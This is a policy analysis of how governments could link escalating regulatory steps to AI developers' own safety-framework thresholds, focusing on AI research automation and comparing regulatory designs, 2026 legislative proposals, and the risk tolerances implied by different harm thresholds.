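# Linking Government Escalation Rungs to AI Developers' Own Safety Thresholds

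## What safety frameworks and escalation ladders are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and which safeguards it will apply once a model has them. An escalation ladder is a planned series of government responses, each stricter than the last. A government can link the two by using a developer's own danger threshold to decide when to act, or by making the developer's promised safeguards compulsory.

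AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, up to full replacement, is a natural case for such a link. An automated researcher need not cause harm directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research non-profit that tests frontier models, describes the concern that capabilities, including dangerous ones, could grow or spread faster than anyone can ensure oversight and safeguards. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold in its own framework.

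### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework starts from a threat, which is a plausible way a model could lead to severe harm. The developer uses the threat to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model makes that harm possible and stronger safeguards become necessary. Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. Safeguards lower the risk, for example by limiting access, monitoring, or securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). Someone must then decide whether to continue, hold back, or stop.

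OpenAI went through this process in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattack risk, High and Critical. One way for a model to count as Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" this level in Astra and was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI then ran more evaluations. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, during expert-led testing, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits. On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first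 model at that level, and tied the release to stronger safeguards.

OpenAI acted on suspicion, more than three weeks before it had a finding. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, describes the measures it took in the meantime: tighter security for research environments, more alignment research, and wider monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But InfoQ notes that Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests of the model, records a substantial decline in how well monitors can use that reasoning. So OpenAI was extending a safeguard that worked less well on the model it was responding to. A developer can apply every measure on its list without establishing that the measures are enough.

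OpenAI's two levels differ in when safeguards must be in place. At High, a model needs robust safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. At Critical, it also needs safeguards against the harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This difference matters for AI research automation because a model that automates research does so through internal deployment at the company that built it, and may never be released to the public.

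Not every framework has all the parts. METR compared twelve of them as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to bring out a model's full capability | 7 |

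Companies promise safeguards more readily than they promise to stop. The low figure for full-capability testing is probably the more troubling one for a government, because a threshold depends on accurate testing. If a test underestimates a model, the model could cross the threshold undetected.

Even fewer companies, six of the twelve, track AI research automation as a threat: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta mentions it only as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities. A law that referred to "the developer's AI research threshold" would therefore have had no matching threshold in half of the frameworks METR examined, although the other half includes those of several leading developers.

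### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023. The first example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September that year (Anthropic, 2023), and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

Governments became involved in May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul and sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. Four more joined later. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and state what they would do if a model reached one. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks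 below the thresholds.

Under the text, companies are to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share with those actors details that they cannot make public. But each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue, and the text contains no penalty for breaking a promise. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supporting the commitments and adding that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

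Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, after a complete rewrite in February 2026.

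Laws have begun to require safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic supported several state transparency laws, but by June 2026 it considered transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to play a more substantial role.

### A four-rung ladder for AI research automation

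Governments can take a larger role without imposing the heaviest measures at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research, and wrote that more aggressive regulation might become necessary if AI systems grew more threatening, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). With an escalation ladder, officials decide in advance what will count as more threatening and what measures will follow.

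Each rung of the ladder has an entry condition and brings powers or duties. The four rungs below are an illustration, not any government's policy.

- Rung 1, reporting: once AI systems do a substantial part of a developer's research work, the developer must report its evaluation results and its internal deployment of its strongest models to the government.
- Rung 2, outside evaluation: once the developer can no longer rule out that it has met its AI research threshold, it must give independent evaluators access to its models and to the evidence behind its judgement.
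- Rung 3, mandatory safeguards: once the developer or the evaluators conclude that the developer has met the threshold, the safeguards it promised for that level become legal duties.
- Rung 4, restrictions on development: once those safeguards are missing, failing, or unable to keep up with the models, the government may limit or halt further training and internal deployment.

The duties are cumulative, so a developer on rung 3 still reports and still admits evaluators. Rungs 2 and 3 differ in the strength of the evidence. Had a similar ladder existed for cyber capabilities, OpenAI would have reached rung 2 with its statement in early August and rung 3 25 days later, on 1 September. Most legislatures need longer than that to schedule a hearing, which is the best argument for writing the steps down beforehand. But if models improve fast enough, a government could reach rung 3 before its outside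 evaluators have finished the work of rung 2.

Some real proposals come close to this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems in a self-sustaining loop. Amodei presents the five elements as parts of one law, but they run roughly from lighter to heavier measures, and the first four have rough counterparts on the illustrative ladder.

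### Why a government would borrow a company's thresholds

If a government tried to write entry conditions without the companies, the easiest to check would be a compute threshold, a limit on the computing power used to train a model. But compute is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, recommends it as a first filter at most, partly because progress in algorithms has shown that it may be possible to build high-risk systems with less compute than people had believed. Experts in an Oxford survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too risky. The objection about algorithms is stronger for research automation, because better algorithms are among the things an automated researcher would produce.

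Risk thresholds are the other alternative. They limit the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Frontier AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood failure modes, and the Frontier Model Forum considers reliable estimates hard to produce for now. In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). A finished set would reduce governments' need to borrow developers' capability thresholds, but the developers' thresholds already exist, along with threat analysis and tests.

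Developers also see the models first. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Officials depend largely on the company that holds such models to learn what they can do. A few days earlier, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. This second-hand account from anonymous sources does not establish that the models are dangerous, but it does suggest that the companies have the relevant knowledge well before anyone else.

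Several developers define their thresholds for research automation by comparison with their own staff or their own past rate of progress. Outsiders cannot measure either without the company's records.

### Why borrowing is awkward

The company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results also loses money and competitive position when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI paused work on its next flagship model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that caution requires such sacrifices.

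This matters more because companies must use judgement to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The November filing was also a judgement call. Zinner explains that Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, while the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Still, with that much room for interpretation, Anthropic could have waited to file, and outsiders could not easily have proved it wrong.

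Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait to declare that they had crossed their own safety thresholds, which is evidence against the view that no company will ever admit to doing so. Their declarations are weaker evidence about what would happen under a government escalation ladder, because the companies had largely designed the consequences themselves. If the same declaration also brought outside evaluators, legal duties and possible limits on training, a company would have more to lose by being honest.

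### Which way the link runs

A developer's finding that it has met its own safety threshold can trigger a government step, as it does at the entrance to rungs 2 and 3. That step depends on where the developer set the threshold and whether it admits to crossing it.

A link can also run from the state to the company. The government moves a developer onto a rung, perhaps based on what outside evaluators report, and the safeguards in the developer's framework become compulsory. This kind of link depends less on the developer's candour about crossing a threshold than on the quality of its promises. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* largely did not agree on what companies should do after a breach, so there is little settled opinion to judge those promises by. Sometimes there is no promise to enforce. Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research but, by METR's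 count, no conditions for halting development, so a government that reached rung 4 with Amazon would have to write those conditions itself.

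## Choosing how company thresholds and government rungs are connected

A drafter tying safety frameworks to an escalation ladder has to decide who sets the capability threshold, who judges whether a model has crossed it, and who picks the safeguards that follow. There are five main ways to divide these decisions between company and state.

1. Declaration trigger: a developer's announcement that it has met its own threshold brings duties that the state wrote in advance.
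2. Compulsory promises: a government decision turns the developer's promised safeguards into legal duties.
3. Framework-compliance law: a statute requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer.
4. State minimum: developers still write their own frameworks, but a regulator sets standards that every framework must meet.
5. Hazard scale: the state defines levels of danger and the safeguards for each, and developers classify their models against them.

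### What each design gains and gives up

If a declaration trigger had been in force in November, Anthropic's securities filing could have brought outside evaluators into the company without officials having to measure anything. A legislature could write such a law quickly because it wouldn't have to devise its own test or definition. However, the duties would fall first on the company with the lowest threshold and the most candid staff. A competitor with equally capable models and a higher threshold would have no duties. The six companies in METR's comparison that do not track AI research automation as a threat could never set off the trigger.

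If a government makes a company's safety promises compulsory, the company no longer decides whether it has crossed a threshold. The regulator does not have to design monitoring for systems it has never run, and a developer can hardly object that its own safeguards are impractical. But the vaguest promises produce the lightest duties, which would give companies a reason to make the next version vaguer. Companies also wrote these documents as voluntary policies, not legal rules. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for "robust" safeguards at its High level, and a court would have to decide what that word requires.

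Framework-compliance laws are the most familiar design, since California's SB 53 works this way and the EU's Code of Practice has similar features. They make it illegal for a company to break its own safety commitments, which is a real gain, but they still let the company set its own thresholds. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, regulators then receive biological risk evaluations that are difficult to compare, because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Evaluations of research automation would probably be even harder to compare, because several companies' thresholds depend on internal measures.

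A state minimum lets the regulator reject a weak framework, but to do that well, the regulator has to be able to judge whether a framework is adequate. The minimum could also become the norm, as companies with stricter frameworks see competitors pass with weaker ones.

A hazard scale removes companies' incentive to write weak frameworks, because the same scale applies to all of them. It also requires the most knowledge from the government, which must know how dangerous each capability is, which safeguards work against it, and when to revise both assessments.

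### What the theory of co-regulation requires

Legal scholars studied this division of labour in other industries long before AI developers had safety frameworks. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a form of co-regulation they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company's compliance staff then do most of the inspecting and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. The state can punish a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law. The state minimum comes closest to this model. A framework-compliance law also lets the state punish breaches, but it doesn't require the regulator to approve the company's rules.

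Ayres and Braithwaite combined this with an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion at the base and, if a company resists, moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the loss of the company's licence at the tip. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

A company moves up this pyramid by behaving badly. The escalation ladder that AI needs is different, because a company whose conduct has been perfect would still move up it by building a more capable model. A drafter could easily confuse the two, and the illustrative ladder mixes them at rung 4, where restrictions follow if safeguards are missing (which may be the company's fault) or can't keep up with the models (which may not be). A statute needs both scales, so that duties increase with capability and penalties increase with misconduct at any rung.

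Ayres and Braithwaite expected their approach to work under certain conditions, which frontier AI meets unevenly. One condition is that the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve that companies believe it will use. The US government has something close to this. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Companies no doubt take that seriously, but a company that cannot tell which conduct will bring the sanction has little reason to change its conduct. Blocking a model's public release also does not stop it from doing research inside the company.

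Regulator and company must also deal with each other repeatedly, so that both have reason to cooperate. They will, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The harder problem is that the pyramid calls for leniency toward early offences. This makes sense for a factory whose first spill does limited damage, but if automated research made capabilities outrun oversight, the regulator might have no useful chance to respond more firmly later. Whether automated research would have that effect is still disputed.

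Their last condition is that outsiders, such as public-interest groups, can see enough to notice when the regulator becomes lenient. Frontier AI meets this condition poorly. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments.

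In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examine when a government should require companies to plan instead of telling them what to do. Prescribing a practice suits an industry whose companies are similar enough for one remedy to work for all. A regulator can prescribe a result if it can measure that result at a reasonable cost. Requiring companies to plan works better when they differ and results are hard to measure. In food safety, one of their cases, inspectors cannot test every piece of meat for bacteria, so the law requires processors to find and control the points where contamination can occur.

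Frontier AI clearly meets the condition that results be hard to measure, because nobody can measure the probability that automated research will lead to a catastrophe, and the absence of one so far is weak evidence. It only partly meets the condition that companies differ. Companies organise their research differently, so oversight of automated researchers probably calls for planning rules. Weight security seems better suited to fixed rules, because the threat of theft is much the same at every company. Record-keeping also seems suited to fixed rules. A good statute could therefore prescribe some safeguards and leave others to the developer's framework.

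Planning rules also depend on either some overlap between the company's interest and the public's or a regulator who can check the plans. A meat processor loses customers if its products make them sick, whereas a developer that automates research too fast gets better models sooner, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. Coglianese and Lazer also studied a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. Such a law can work if planning reveals ways to save money, but AI safeguards mostly add expense and delay. A law that holds developers only to plans they choose themselves therefore relies on an overlap of interests that may be small.

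### Proposals that start from the company's framework

The two leading American developers published federal proposals in June 2026, and both start from the framework-compliance design. OpenAI asked Congress to build on the state laws. Developers would publish frameworks, evaluate severe risks, including progress towards recursive self-improvement, and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for frontier models, would also evaluate the most capable models before public release once it had the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

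A government ladder needs a rung at which someone can call a halt, and OpenAI's June proposal has none. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline trigger a time-limited extension by default. That small change would solve much of the problem, but CAISI would still have no power to refuse.

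By September OpenAI's position had shifted somewhat. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory, capability-based national regulation. He wanted governments to develop common measures of AI-driven research and shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop". Shared bars would point towards a state minimum or a hazard scale, but Lehane did not specify who would write them or who could enforce them, and he still presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals on pacing "soon". The details of those proposals will matter more than the call for mandatory rules, since, as Stanciuc (2026) remarks in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, a company asking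 for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind.

Anthropic (2026) would also require developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and it lists automated research among four covered risks. A framework would have to include evaluation methods, mitigations, an accountable officer and a process for making changes, but not a capability threshold. A developer could arguably meet these requirements with a framework that never states when stronger safeguards become necessary, in which case a declaration trigger would have no threshold to refer to.

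Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on enforcement. Its options for policymakers include an agency that could fine a developer, prohibit it from deploying further models until it corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One suggested limit would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. These violations include missing reports, giving an evaluator too little access, and a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards.

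This is a declaration trigger that the evaluator, as well as the company, can set off. That makes it much more robust than one that depends on the company alone, provided that the evaluator is competent and the company has not picked a lenient one. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the better ones. However, the proposal's remedies concern deployment and none of them limits further training, so it provides no response at the top of the ladder for research automation.

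In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act takes a similar approach. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions for frontier AI frameworks, independent verification organisations (private bodies that check developers) and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The last of these may be the beginnings of a government-set minimum. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece by advocates of a similar national framework, describes the basic bargain, in which large developers publish and follow their own plans for catastrophic risk, are audited by outside organisations, and face penalties for noncompliance.

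### Proposals in which the state sets the standard

ARI's blueprint is the fullest version of the state minimum. Every covered developer would publish a framework for five kinds of risk, including automated AI research. The framework would set out thresholds, evaluation methods, conditions for stopping, and the point at which the developer notifies federal authorities. The regulator would then set minimum standards based on developers' commitments, CAISI's analysis and independent research, and would raise those standards in later cycles. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. This rule would prevent backsliding, but someone would have to compare the safety margins of quite different safeguards, and that comparison may be a matter of opinion.

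ARI separates two checks that a framework-compliance law treats as one: compliance assurance, which establishes whether the developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance, which establishes whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance assurance, but the government would never delegate adequacy assurance. Adequacy assurance is the approval step from enforced self-regulation, and it is the main reason to prefer ARI's design to a law that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

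Developers would file extra confidential reports on research automation every quarter, with figures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and would report any material change within four business days. Reports of a change would list any framework responses it had activated, so they could serve as a declaration trigger for the lower rungs. ARI adds that a truthful disclosure alone should never bring a penalty.

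ARI's blueprint fits research automation badly because it calls for thresholds based on model behaviour or evaluation results. Anthropic based its November declaration partly on its overall rate of progress, which describes the company rather than a model. A statute that copied ARI's wording might therefore not cover the only declaration of this kind so far. The quarterly reports might fill that gap, but only if the regulator could act on them.

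The other problem is the emergency power, which would let senior officials halt development or internal deployment for 72 hours, and for longer if they petitioned a court within that time. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a similar limit in a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers in October, under which the government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model that speeds up research may never pose an imminent harm itself. The danger comes from what its successors can do, and by the time that harm is imminent, the research has already happened. A ladder for research automation therefore needs a power to act when oversight is lost. ARI partly supplies one by requiring frameworks to contain conditions for stopping, and by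 saying that a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate should halt further work until it is resolved.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, calls for a full government hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards match the hazard level. The proposal is modelled on nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

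The comparison with nuclear facilities and biosafety levels supports a scale less than it first seems to. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by the kind and quantity of radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. Biosafety levels are a closer match, but the main American manual for them is guidance, and it leaves much of the risk assessment to each laboratory. Unlike a stored virus, a model can also gain abilities when someone connects it to new software.

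The proposed levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not research automation. Research automation overlaps with loss of control, since humans could lose control by no longer understanding an automated research programme, but a model could greatly accelerate research long before that. A government that adopted this scale as written would still need a threshold for research automation, the running example for this ladder, either from a company or of its own.

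Congress has meanwhile moved towards more state control. In September, senators were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By 4 December there were three serious bills (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026): the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require government approval before any advanced model is released. A company's threshold would then be evidence in its application for approval and would no longer determine when the government steps in.

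### Measurements and assessors that do not exist yet

Khan's wider criticism of OpenAI's blueprint applies to most of these proposals. She argues that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence and that the first steps are missing. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and there are few qualified auditors. Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Six months for a complete AI hazard scale therefore looks very optimistic.

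Khan also warns that a neutral statute could end up enforcing the industry's preferences if developers help define the benchmarks for what counts as dangerous. OpenAI would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, because the expertise is largely inside the companies, but she wants published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body.

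Some of the five designs depend on this missing work more than others. A hazard scale cannot operate without common measurements, and a state minimum needs at least a rough idea of what good measurements look like. A declaration trigger can start with each company's own measure, even if it is flawed. That is a reason to begin with the designs that rely on companies and to build public capacity while those designs are in use. Khan's concern about sequence, however, is a reason to delay preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. If Congress displaced the state laws before the federal system worked, neither would bind anyone.

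### Private regulators as an alternative

If the government lacks the expertise to regulate AI companies, it could license private regulators to do it. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wants, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes.

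Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made the case for a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, government-authorised private bodies would write safety standards and audit the developers that opted in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations. Ball argues that legislatures and agencies are too slow and have too little technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that courts would make rules unpredictably, one lawsuit at a time.

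Ball is right about speed, and Khan's example of the cyber reporting law supports him. But because companies would choose their own regulators, competition among regulators can reward leniency as well as skill. Revoking a regulator's licence corrects this only if officials can recognise bad oversight, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Ball's incentive, protection against lawsuits over customers' misuse, also suits research automation poorly. The main risk there comes from a developer's use of its own models, so this protection would give the developer little reason to join.

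Khan doubts that a private market is needed, since she counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly. ARI would begin with government examiners and add private verifiers only where enough accredited capacity existed. A public fund would pay the verifiers, and ARI would limit how much revenue each could earn from one developer. ARI also rejects legal immunity for developers that pass. Starting with public examiners seems better for a small group of companies with unusually sensitive internal systems, as long as Congress provides enough money to hire them.

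### Combining the designs on one ladder

A ladder for AI research automation can use different designs at different rungs. As a modest minimum, the state must first require every covered framework to contain a threshold for research automation. A company's declarations can then move it onto rungs 1 and 2, where it loses relatively little by being candid. Compulsory promises suit rung 3, with a state minimum for companies that promised too little. At rung 4, the state has to write the restrictions itself.

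A hazard scale could later replace parts of this. Cyber is a more likely place to start than research automation, because an evaluator can watch a model attack a test network, while most evidence of automated research is in a company's internal records.

| Design | Who sets the threshold | Who judges the crossing | Who picks the safeguard | Closest 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration trigger | Developer | Developer | State, through duties written in advance | Part of Anthropic's enforcement options, with an evaluator added |
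| Compulsory promises | State, as the entry condition of a rung | State | Developer | None as its main mechanism |
| Framework-compliance law | Developer | Developer, with auditors checking in some versions | Developer | OpenAI's June blueprint; the base of Anthropic's proposal |
| State minimum | Developer, at or above the state's standard | Developer first, then government examiners | Developer, at or above the state's standard | ARI's blueprint |
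| Hazard scale | State | Developer classifies, state checks | State | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |

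## Comparing the government's tolerance for risk with the companies'

To write a capability threshold, a developer has to decide how much harm would be too much and how high a chance of that harm to accept. This decision is the developer's risk tolerance, although the threshold reads like a technical description of what a model can do. A government that adopts the threshold also adopts that tolerance, which may be quite different from its own.

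### How a threshold contains a judgement about risk

Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and the developer sets its threshold at the level of ability where one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Just below that level, the developer requires no special safeguards, so it accepts about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year (10 × 1/1,000). If it moves the threshold to the level where one attempt in a hundred would succeed, it accepts almost 10%. These figures are invented, but every threshold implies some accepted level of risk, even if nobody has calculated it.

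In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies first state how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also consider regulators the most appropriate people to decide how much risk is too much.

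OpenAI has not published a figure of this kind in either of its two frameworks. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, requires the remaining risk to fall within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, so in practice it may accept less risk than the wording suggests. But without a probability, a regulator can compare only the severity of the harms each document covers.

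### Severity lines in California law and OpenAI's frameworks

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, their summary for the law firm Skadden. OpenAI's compliance framework sets nearly the same threshold for harm, while its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher one.

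| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, as summarised by Kumayama and colleagues | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's compliance framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

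The first two rows differ on injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would meet California's threshold but not the number in OpenAI's compliance framework. The framework might still cover such an attack, because OpenAI offers the number as one example of severe harm. But a statute that copied only the number would not count injuries.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a high threshold for harm so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and OpenAI uses other safety measures for smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to organise a company's work but a poor basis for a government trigger, because most governments would want to act well before an incident that could kill thousands.

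But the Preparedness Framework is broader than SB 53 in some respects. A cyberattack that stopped payments for weeks might cause enormous economic damage while destroying little property. SB 53 also counts a harm only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. AI research automation matters under SB 53 only if it leads to one of these, whereas OpenAI tracks it as a separate category. A regulator that adopted California's definition would therefore count smaller harms but cover research automation only indirectly.

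### What the difference means in numbers

To compare the lines, we assume that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an incident exactly at each line. We read "thousands" as 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, about the lowest readings of those words, and count a serious injury the same as a death.

| | SB 53 line | Preparedness Framework line | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
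| Expected deaths or serious injuries per year | 0.005 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Expected financial damage per year | $100,000 | $20 million | 200 |
| Probability at the higher line that would equalise the harm to people | | 1 in 400,000 | |
| Probability at the higher line that would equalise the financial damage | | 1 in 2 million | |

A regulator who accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident at California's threshold would therefore have to require a chance 40 to 200 times smaller at OpenAI's threshold to keep the expected harm the same.

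The calculation understates the risk that the higher threshold allows, because it assumes each incident would kill exactly the threshold number of people. A limit on attacks that kill more than 50 people also covers those that kill more than 2,000, but a limit that starts at 2,000 doesn't cover smaller attacks. How much additional risk this allows depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger, which nobody knows for AI. If incidents with ten times as many deaths are ten times rarer, a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 2,000 deaths implies a 1 in 250 chance of exceeding 50.

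A risk of 1 in 250 is very high by the standards of another industry. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, such as a chemical plant, as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A developer at 1 in 250 would exceed that limit twentyfold. Even an operator below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

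The British figure applies to one site, so an AI regulator would have to decide what the equivalent of a site is. If five frontier developers each operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. A limit per model would allow even more risk, since each developer has several models. A statute therefore needs to state whether its limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

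### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a kind of capability. Marginal risk is what one model adds to the existing risk. A company that considers only marginal risk can accept a risk that a government would not.

Suppose five equally capable and equally well-protected models are on the market, and there is a 1% chance per year that attackers use one of them to cause a catastrophe. A sixth company then releases a similar model. Attackers gain almost nothing from it, so the company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero. Each of the other five could say the same about its own model. But the 1% risk remains, and it would fall if all six improved their safeguards together. A government can bring about that joint improvement, which no single company can do alone.

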